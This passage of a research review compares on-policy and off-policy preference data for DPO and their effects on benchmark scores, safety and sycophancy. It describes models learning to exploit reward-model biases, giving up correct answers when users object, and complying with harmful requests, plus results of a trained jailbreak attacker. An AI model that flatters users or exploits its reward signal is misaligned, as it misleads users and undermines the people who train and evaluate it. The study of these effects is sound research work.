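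Another result from the same project suggests that fresher data are not always better. On Danish tasks, offline DPO on pairs of EuroLLM's own responses raised the score by about 0.6 points and kept it there. Online DPO, which generated new responses throughout training, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which the policy increasingly exploits the reward model's biases. They call the finding suggestive because it covers one language and the online runs used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

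This need not contradict the earlier experiments. EuroLLM had already gone through alignment tuning, and DPO changed its scores by only a point or so in most languages. Tang and colleagues found that slightly outdated samples work as well as current ones. If tuning changes a policy only slightly, pairs sampled from it at the start remain nearly on-policy throughout, and fresh samples add little but still expose the model to the reward model's errors.

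## The case that quality, variety and the model's starting point matter more

A model sometimes learns more from other models' responses than from its own. In some experiments, preference pairs written by other models have produced gains more than twice as large, and the better source has changed after one round of training. These results support the rival view that a response's source matters less than its quality, the variety of the data and what the model can already do.

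Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared three models at different stages of training. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SFT and preference tuning. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) had gone through SFT only. Phi-2 (2.7 billion) was a base model, which the team put through SFT on the same chat data as Zephyr.

Each model then went through two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts. The off-policy rounds used UltraFeedback's own response pairs, while in the on-policy rounds the current model wrote two new responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the benchmark's correction for length. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own.

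| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback's in both rounds. In the first round, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback and 5.6 from its own responses. After training on UltraFeedback, it gained another 12.5 points from its own responses but only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data. (The paper's discussion of Zephyr reverses the ratios between these gains, but the win rates in its table are clear.) Zephyr also finished 11 points higher with off-policy data first than with on-policy data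 first. Phi-2 did better with off-policy data in every comparison, but the differences are small. Its first-round gain of 0.16 points is equivalent to about one prompt in 805.

### Two stages, or a vote on quality

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing tuning into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely writes responses the judge rates highly, so it benefits most from diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones, which it can often generate itself. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its round on UltraFeedback.

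To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of the data's source, the team trained Zephyr on a third dataset, in which Llama-3 had written both responses to each prompt. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr but, like Zephyr's own pairs, come from a single model. They were also better written than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly picked Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response about 59% of the time.

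| Data for Zephyr | Gain in the first round | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses and Zephyr's own gave almost the same gain, so using on-policy data made no visible difference. The Llama-3 data were better written than UltraFeedback but helped less than half as much, so quality didn't decide the result either, and something else about UltraFeedback must have helped.

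It is less clear that this was diversity. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses during training. This reflects the contrast within each pair more than the range of responses across the dataset, and DPO works by increasing a very similar quantity. The experiment may show that Zephyr needed pairs with clear differences, whether or not the dataset was varied.

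The team also proposes a way to tell which stage a model is in. For each of 2,000 prompts kept out of training, PairRM compares two responses from the current model with two from the fixed dataset, making four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half of all the comparisons, it is in the second stage and should train on them. The procedure costs about 3% as much as one pass of training. (A caption in the paper defines the resulting score as the fixed dataset's share of the wins, but the stages it assigns make sense only if the score is the model's own share.)

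This vote correctly predicted the better data source in 14 of 15 cases. The cases covered the original three models plus Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, each tested from three starting points: untuned, after an off-policy round and after an on-policy round. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, the vote was right in 8 of 9 cases for the original three models.

The stage account adds little to these predictions. The team first assigned the stages by looking at which data had worked better, which only redescribes the results. The vote can be held before training, but it measures only quality, not diversity. A vote between UltraFeedback and Llama-3's responses would probably have favoured Llama-3's, which was the wrong choice for Zephyr's first round. A cruder rule is to use on-policy data if the model's current win rate on AlpacaEval is above some threshold between 14% and 20%. This rule also sorts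 all 15 cases correctly, though only with hindsight.

The vote made one wrong prediction with DPO, for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback then gave the larger gain, 8.5 points against 5.5 for on-policy data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time in a second comparison that followed AlpacaEval's procedure. An account is hard to refute if its proponents can switch to another judge after a wrong prediction. The team also accepts that a model can be in both stages at once, relative to two different datasets. A "stage" therefore describes whether a particular judge currently prefers the model's responses to those in a particular dataset, more than it describes a phase in the model's development.

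### Different tasks and mixed data

Whether on-policy or off-policy data works better may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the dataset's own responses (off-policy) or responses sampled once from the starting model (on-policy). A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets. When they split AlpacaEval's prompts by subject, on-policy data led by 5.7 points on maths and 7.0 on coding, while off-policy data led by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

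One possible reason is that a maths problem usually has one right answer, so the model can learn from the difference between its own correct and incorrect attempts. A request for a story has many good answers, and other models can supply kinds that this one would not write. The evidence for this split is thin. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, an average of about 50 each, so one or two answers can account for a three-point lead in a category. The maths results also show which answer a GPT-4 model preferred, which may not be the correct one.

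The paper's stronger finding is that a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data beats either source alone. The method, SIMPLEMIX, draws responses from the two sources with equal probability and keeps the total number of pairs unchanged. The next table shows length-corrected win rates for two starting models and two sets of prompts.

| Starting model and prompts | Off-policy | On-policy | Mixture |
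|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that the mixture scored an average of 6.03 points higher than the single sources and 3.05 points higher than two more complicated ways of combining them. Both figures match the averages for the Tülu model alone. For Llama-3.1, the corresponding gains are about 3.0 and 1.8 points. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, the mixture averaged about one point higher than either source in most settings.

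Variety alone does not explain the benefit. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama-3.1 itself by raising the sampling temperature or asking it for an answer unlike its previous ones. The higher temperatures gave win rates of 26% to 27%, compared with 24.4% for the untuned model, while the requests for variety gave only 21.4%. The reward model rated these responses far lower than the mixed data, so the added variety had come with a loss of quality.

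Another of their tests compared quality directly with closeness to the model. They trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by their reward scores, by their probability under the model, by the difference in reward between the two responses, or by how dissimilar the responses were. Selecting by reward score worked best unless they kept as much as half of the dataset. Adding only the best 40% of UltraFeedback to on-policy data also worked better than the ordinary mixture.

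### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, go further and argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. Their argument starts from a formula for the policy that DPO aims at. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

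$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For two responses $a$ and $b$, the dataset ranks $a$ above $b$ with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ above $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's margin, $\beta\Delta(a)-\beta\Delta(b)$, equals the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. That holds for every pair if $\beta\Delta(y)$ equals $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant, which gives the formula.

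Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. They argue that the rejected responses matter less because two very different sets of them can give similar ratios of chosen to rejected probability for responses that are common among the chosen ones.

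The experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A reward model sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers from best to worst. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from the "low" tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

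In the first comparison, a better chosen response also meant a wider gap between the two responses, so the team ran a further test to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

### Learning from the gap

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the opposite claim, that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write better ones than both. In the paper's simplest demonstration, "quality" is the number of bold section headings in a response. Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was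 preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after DPO was 6.1.

The formula above allows this kind of overshoot, in which the policy moves well past the chosen responses in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues illustrate their ceiling with $\beta=1$, but they note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, relative to a response equally common in both.

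The main experiment by Geng and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, treating the larger model's response as better without using a judge. The resulting model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the model tuned on Tülu 3's own pairs, 57.2 for the starting model and 57.5 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Entirely off-policy pairs from weak models had therefore matched a much more expensive dataset that included some on-policy responses.

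The team then made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, and used GPT-4o to rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered until it matched that of the model being tuned, and mattered little beyond that. Two datasets made the model worse. Both ranked responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen above those from a smaller version, which had 32 billion parameters in one dataset and 14 billion in the other. During training on these pairs, the model became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected response. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than anything the model writes, making them less likely teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

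They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student model and two teachers are each represented by a vector, and the closer a vector's direction is to the correct one, the more accurate the model. Training the student to prefer the labels of the better teacher, $\theta_c$, over those of the worse teacher, $\theta_r$, moves it on average in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

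This difference always points partly towards the correct answer, because $\theta_c$ is closer to it than $\theta_r$ is. The teachers' mistakes also affect the student, but in a high-dimensional space they are usually unrelated to the student's own mistakes and so rarely make those worse. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

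Both papers tuned the same model, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. Part of it comes from how they measured performance. The large effects that Pan and colleagues found are on AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the answer it prefers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, all their UltraFeedback runs in the first test scored between 78.6% and 80.8%. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, only one of which is AlpacaEval. The papers' data may also cover different ranges of quality. UltraFeedback contains responses from models as weak as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. If the lower tiers of chosen responses were worse than what Tülu could already write, poor results from training on them would fit both papers' findings.

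### One pair of models or many

Taking every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another has a drawback. The two models differ in habits as well as in quality, and the model in training can learn the habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature of style predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a rule that looks at nothing else picks the chosen response with accuracy

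$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, and one uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. A larger dataset from the same two models doesn't help, because it has the same difference. With many models, the response from the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points become less useful as a shortcut.

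Curci and colleagues found a large effect. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks when trained on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge. With new responses to the same prompts from a single pair of models, it lost 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. Six other models also did better with the original data. These comparisons change both the number of models writing responses and the labeller, but Curci and colleagues report that using responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. Geng and colleagues had found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did as well with Qwen 2.5 pairs as with its original data, so the effect seems to vary with the models involved.

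The Allen Institute for AI used both kinds of data to train Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model as follows.

| Number of pairs | How the developers made them |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B's response as chosen, Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected |
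| 125,000 | Responses from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner and loser |
| 10,000 | Synthetic conversations with several turns |

This recipe relies on other models' responses and on a clear difference between the two responses in each pair. As a side effect, the Qwen3 pairs made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

A separate Olmo 3 model, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made this model worse. But preference tuning improved it when the developers used the same texts as chosen responses and paired them with much weaker ones.

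### When people write the chosen response

Some methods treat a human-written answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by pairing each answer in an SFT dataset with the answer that the latest version of the model gives to the same prompt. The method assumes that the dataset's answer is better, so nobody compares the two.

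Pan and colleagues prove that a close relative of this method, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy at every step, is nearly equivalent to SFT. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives nearly every pair the same weight, about one half. Because the rejected responses are samples from the policy, DPO pushes each one down in proportion to how often the policy already writes it, and these pushes almost cancel out on average. The remaining update is SFT on the chosen responses, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

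Their results were consistent with the theorem. On UltraFeedback's best responses, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% and plain SFT reached 35.8%. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The result does not extend to the usual kind of online DPO, where both responses are sampled from the policy and the only information is which one won.

Very little of this evidence concerns human writing. SPIN's original experiments used answers from UltraChat, a dataset that ChatGPT generated. Volunteers wrote the conversations in Open Assistant 2, but Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models and ranked them all with a reward model, so a "best" response could come from a volunteer or a model. HelpSteer2, which Li and Khashabi used, mixes some human-written responses with those of several models, and Li and Khashabi's results do not separate the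 human-written responses from the models' responses.

Human text and human labels also tend to come together, as in the Reddit answers of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A clean test would collect human and model responses to the same prompts, have both people and a model label each set, and train a separate model on each of the four combinations. None of these studies does this. When a model tuned on "human preference data" behaves differently from one tuned on synthetic data, the cause could be who wrote the responses, who labeled them, or both.

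### The reply from the on-policy side

Defenders of on-policy data can object first to the judge. Zephyr's large first-round gain from UltraFeedback came with answers more than twice as long on average, while training on its own responses lengthened them by about half. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for lists, headings or a helpful tone. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a prompt asks for a word to complete the sentence "She was wearing a ____ dress." The untuned Zephyr answered "Red". After two off-policy rounds, it gave a numbered list of ten words with explanations, and after an off-policy and then an on-policy round, it gave a similar list with full sentences for the items. Its benchmark score had tripled or quadrupled, but "Red" is arguably the best answer. UltraFeedback also includes some of GPT-4's own responses, and Li and Khashabi cite evidence that AI judges favour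 their own writing. However, the objection to the judge also applies to Llama-3's advantage from on-policy data, which was measured on the same benchmark and also came with longer answers.

On-policy data most clearly underperformed off-policy data with weak models. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B all started with win rates below 6%, and Sun and colleagues drew only two responses per prompt from each. Many of the pairs must have compared one poor answer with another, and coverage theory predicts little gain from a model's own samples in such cases. Their size doesn't fully explain this, since on-policy training clearly helped models with 1.4 billion parameters, though mostly on summarization, a narrower task. Drawing more responses per prompt might have helped the weak models.

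In these comparisons, the quality of the responses also varies with their source. For Phi-2, the alternatives were UltraFeedback, which includes text from GPT-4, and responses from Phi-2 itself, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. When Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on excellent responses from a finished online policy, it hardly improved, which suggests that quality is not enough. But both responses in each pair came from the same strong policy, so delta learning would also predict a weak result, as with responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen ranked above those from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

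A better comparison comes from the second round of Zephyr's training. At the start of that round, Zephyr had a win rate of 20.8% on AlpacaEval and the Llama-3 model that wrote the third dataset had 24.6%, so Llama-3's responses were probably at least as good as Zephyr's. Zephyr still gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 8.6 from Llama-3's. Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit when they mixed the trained model's own responses into off-policy data. A 10% share of these responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the off-policy data had very good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the chosen responses were weaker.

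## Effects on safety: harmful requests and sycophancy

Models trained on preference data from different sources can score nearly the same on general tests but respond very differently to harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found this with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained every model with SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts, building the preference pairs in seven ways.

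When the prompts came from UltraFeedback, the choice of training pairs changed each model's average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness by at most about two points. The choice mattered a great deal with PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts. GPT-4o scored the tuned models' responses to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives each model's attack success rate, the percentage of requests it fulfilled. A request counts as fulfilled if the response scored 5.

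| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own, picked by a reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models, picked by a reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Best and worst from a pool of six small models, picked by a reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
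| The dataset's original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger open model's response over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| The dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Every model was safest after training on its own responses and least safe after one of the three direct pairings in the bottom rows. The models' own responses also gave the best result when the experiment was repeated with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. Although GPT-4o is far more capable than any of the six models, Mistral v0.3 fulfilled 52% of the harmful requests after training with GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones, compared with 3% after training on its own responses.

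In the two rows of the table that use the dataset's chosen responses, the average attack success rate was 26% when the rejected responses also came from the dataset and 57% when they came from the model being trained. Chosen responses from outside the model are therefore not enough to explain the worst results, which appear when one writer supplies all the chosen responses and the model being trained supplies all the rejected ones.

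### Learning who wrote the response

Wang and colleagues suggest that in such pairs the model learns to recognize who wrote a response rather than what makes it safe. To test how easy this is, they trained a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the model had written both. Similarly, the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on pairs written entirely by the model.

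An easy cue could prevent further learning, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. When the loss on a pair has fallen to 0.01, the pair's weight is also about 0.01, down from 0.5 at the start. If GPT-4o's writing style is enough to tell the chosen response from the rejected one in every pair, training nearly stops before the model has had to learn anything about harm. A model can adopt that style and still comply with harmful requests.

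Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could tell the two sides of a pair apart moderately well, and higher when it could do so extremely well or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues interpret moderate separability as a "sweet spot". They argue that pairs that are too similar may not differ in safety or may even have contradictory labels.

This evidence is correlational, and attempts to find the cue failed. Training on pairs that ranked the dataset's chosen response above the model's own had led to an attack success rate of 51% in this test. Follow-up experiments removed one difference between the responses at a time. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after stripping stray formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Either the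 model was using a subtler cue, or something else about these pairs made them bad for safety.

Near-perfect separation of preferred and rejected responses can also occur when the model wrote both. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model safer with DPO. In one, the model was trained on pairs it had generated itself. It learned to rank almost all of them correctly, by a wide margin, but its freely written answers did not change at all. The developers blame a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply. Training on a model's own responses is evidently not enough to make it safer, and reaching high ranking accuracy quickly is a poor sign of success, whoever wrote the data.

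The labels could also explain Wang and colleagues' results. In the three direct pairings, a fixed rule labels one response as better, and nobody checks whether it is. All six models had already been through safety SFT, so they presumably refused some of the prompts. If GPT-4o refused the same prompt, the pair contains two refusals that differ only in style. If the chosen response complied where the model had refused, training on the pair teaches the model to comply. A reward model that picks the best and worst of several responses is more likely to find a safe one and an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairings in which a reward model chose the labels. Safety results for those versions would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's full table of safety results doesn't include them.

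Comparing only the three rows where a reward model made the choice gives a fairer estimate of the effect of the responses' source. The average gap between a model's own responses and the pool of 11 models is 8 points, compared with 40 points between its own responses and the GPT-4o pairing. Own responses still did better than the pool on all six models, though by only two or three points on three of them.

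### What 100 requests can show

A three-point gap in this test is a difference of three requests. The test measures whether a model helps with plainly worded, openly harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. It doesn't measure whether the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

The best data source changes under a keyword measure, which counts every response as a successful attack unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, training on responses from the pool of 11 models gave the best or equal best result for all six models. Mistral v0.3 had an attack success rate of 12% when trained on the pool's responses and 68% when trained on its own. The keyword measure is crude because it counts vague or useless answers as harmful, and GPT-4o's judgment is probably more accurate. But the disagreement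 suggests that many models trained on their own responses avoided harm without clearly refusing.

The general and safety results come from different training runs too, the first on UltraFeedback's prompts and the second on PKU-SafeRLHF's, so we can't tell from the similar general scores whether the safest models kept their abilities. The team also didn't measure how often those models refused harmless requests, and a model can score well on AdvBench by refusing too much.

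Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from those of stronger models or humans. The conclusion about humans does not follow, because Alpaca-type models wrote the dataset's chosen responses and people only helped to label them.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili, directly compares human-written refusals with a model's own in tuning a model with 1.9 billion parameters. For the safety part of DPO, the chosen response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when a special instruction told it to refuse. The human refusals were very improbable under the model's own distribution, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget earlier skills. Training on the model's own refusals had neither effect. The report gives no figures, so the size of the difference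 is unknown. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite problem, in which outside text left the six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models refusing too little.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Better evidence that the writers matter comes from tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then objected to each correct answer in 11 different ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

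Training only on that model's Qwen3 pairs, which rank Qwen3-32B's responses above Qwen3-0.6B's, raised the rate to 35%. When the researchers kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's response was always the chosen one, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The data contain almost no examples from which a model could learn to give in to pressure. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations. A search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, and in these both responses do as the user asks. However, the larger of the two Qwen models gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. The formula for DPO's optimum implies that training can amplify any habit that differs between the two models, including one that the training prompts never bring out.

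To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. If $s_C$ is the chosen writer's rate of sycophancy and $s_R$ the rejected writer's, the quantity

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation could partly reflect other differences between the writers. Six other losses that contrast two kinds of response raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, which supports the view that the model learns from the difference between the writers. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a tracing method had flagged as responsible hardly helped, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

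The experiment does not include a model trained on its own responses. If one model writes both responses in every pair, the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero, so the source of the responses should not push the trained model in either direction. The labeller's choices could still push it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite evidence that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response.

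Their own measurements, though, suggest that preference tuning usually adds little sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on versions of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a 3-billion-parameter model) saved after each training stage. After SFT, each model's sycophancy was already at least 92% of its level after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

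These findings conflict less than they seem to. Three of the four increases were on Olmo 3, where Blank and colleagues also found one. The increases differ in size partly because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' closest benchmark to the one Blank and colleagues used had maths and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections. On it, Olmo 3 already gave in 60.5% of the time after SFT, and 63.8% after DPO. Both teams found that Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled from its level after SFT. SFT may set most of a model's sycophancy in a typical recipe, but a poor choice of models to write the preference responses can still change it a great deal.

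### Fresh samples compared with fixed ones

Some safety methods use the same model to write the responses but vary when they are sampled. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts instead of pairs of responses. One prompt is clean, such as a factual question, and the other adds something the model should ignore, such as a claim that a wrong answer is right. The aim is for the model to answer both the same way.

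Their baseline is SFT. The starting model answers the clean prompt once, and the model then learns to reproduce that answer when it sees the altered prompt. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the current model, called the student, answers the altered prompt $\tilde{x}$ afresh throughout training. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the teacher, sees the clean prompt $x$ and scores every token of the student's answer. The score for token $y_t$ is

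$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. Suppose a misleading hint leads the student to give "C" a probability of 60%, while the teacher, which has not seen the hint, gives it 10%. The score is then $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. Averaged over the student's own samples, these scores give a reverse KL divergence.

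For sycophancy, the team trained three models on about 5,000 questions with hints inserted and tested them on 2,000 other questions. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the wrong answer that the user had suggested. The figures in brackets show the increase, in percentage points, over how often it picked the same answer without the hint, to exclude mistakes the model made without the hint.

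| Model | Untrained | SFT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 (10.3) | 12.9 (6.6) | 8.6 (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 (13.3) | 12.0 (6.6) | 8.9 (3.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 (5.6) | 8.7 (3.3) | 6.7 (1.2) |
| Mean | 15.4 (9.7) | 11.2 (5.5) | 8.1 (2.4) |

In one example, a user attributes a wrong answer about lung cancer to "a leading expert". After SFT, Qwen3-8B still recalled the study that pointed to the right answer, then deferred to the expert. After OPCT, it gave the right answer.

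The two methods differed on jailbreaks only when the attacks were new. The untrained models failed about a third of the time against a fixed set of jailbreaks for requests outside the training data, and both methods reduced this to 4% or less. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended model and tested it on 83 further harmful requests, with many tries at each. The attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of these requests against the untrained models, and on at most one of the 83 against any model trained with OPCT.

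The paper gives inconsistent figures for SFT in this test. Its abstract reports that SFT defended successfully 87% of the time on average, while its introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests. The detailed results list attack success rates of 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and zero for gpt-oss-20b, an average defence rate of about 90%. The discussion of the results gives lower attack success rates of 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models, which would raise the average defence rate to about 95%. The 87% must therefore be a defence rate, though it is slightly low. OPCT does defend better than SFT on the two Qwen models, but the gap is between roughly 90% and 99%, much smaller than the gap between 13% and 99% that the introduction's figure implies.

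SFT defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly, but the same training cut the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 90.6% to 6.8% and made it refuse many more harmless requests. OPCT left the maths score at 88.4%. The 28-point loss on MATH-500 mentioned in the abstract probably comes from the sycophancy experiment, where SFT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points and OPCT lowered them by about 7 at most. But jailbreak training with OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's maths score from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as much as SFT did.

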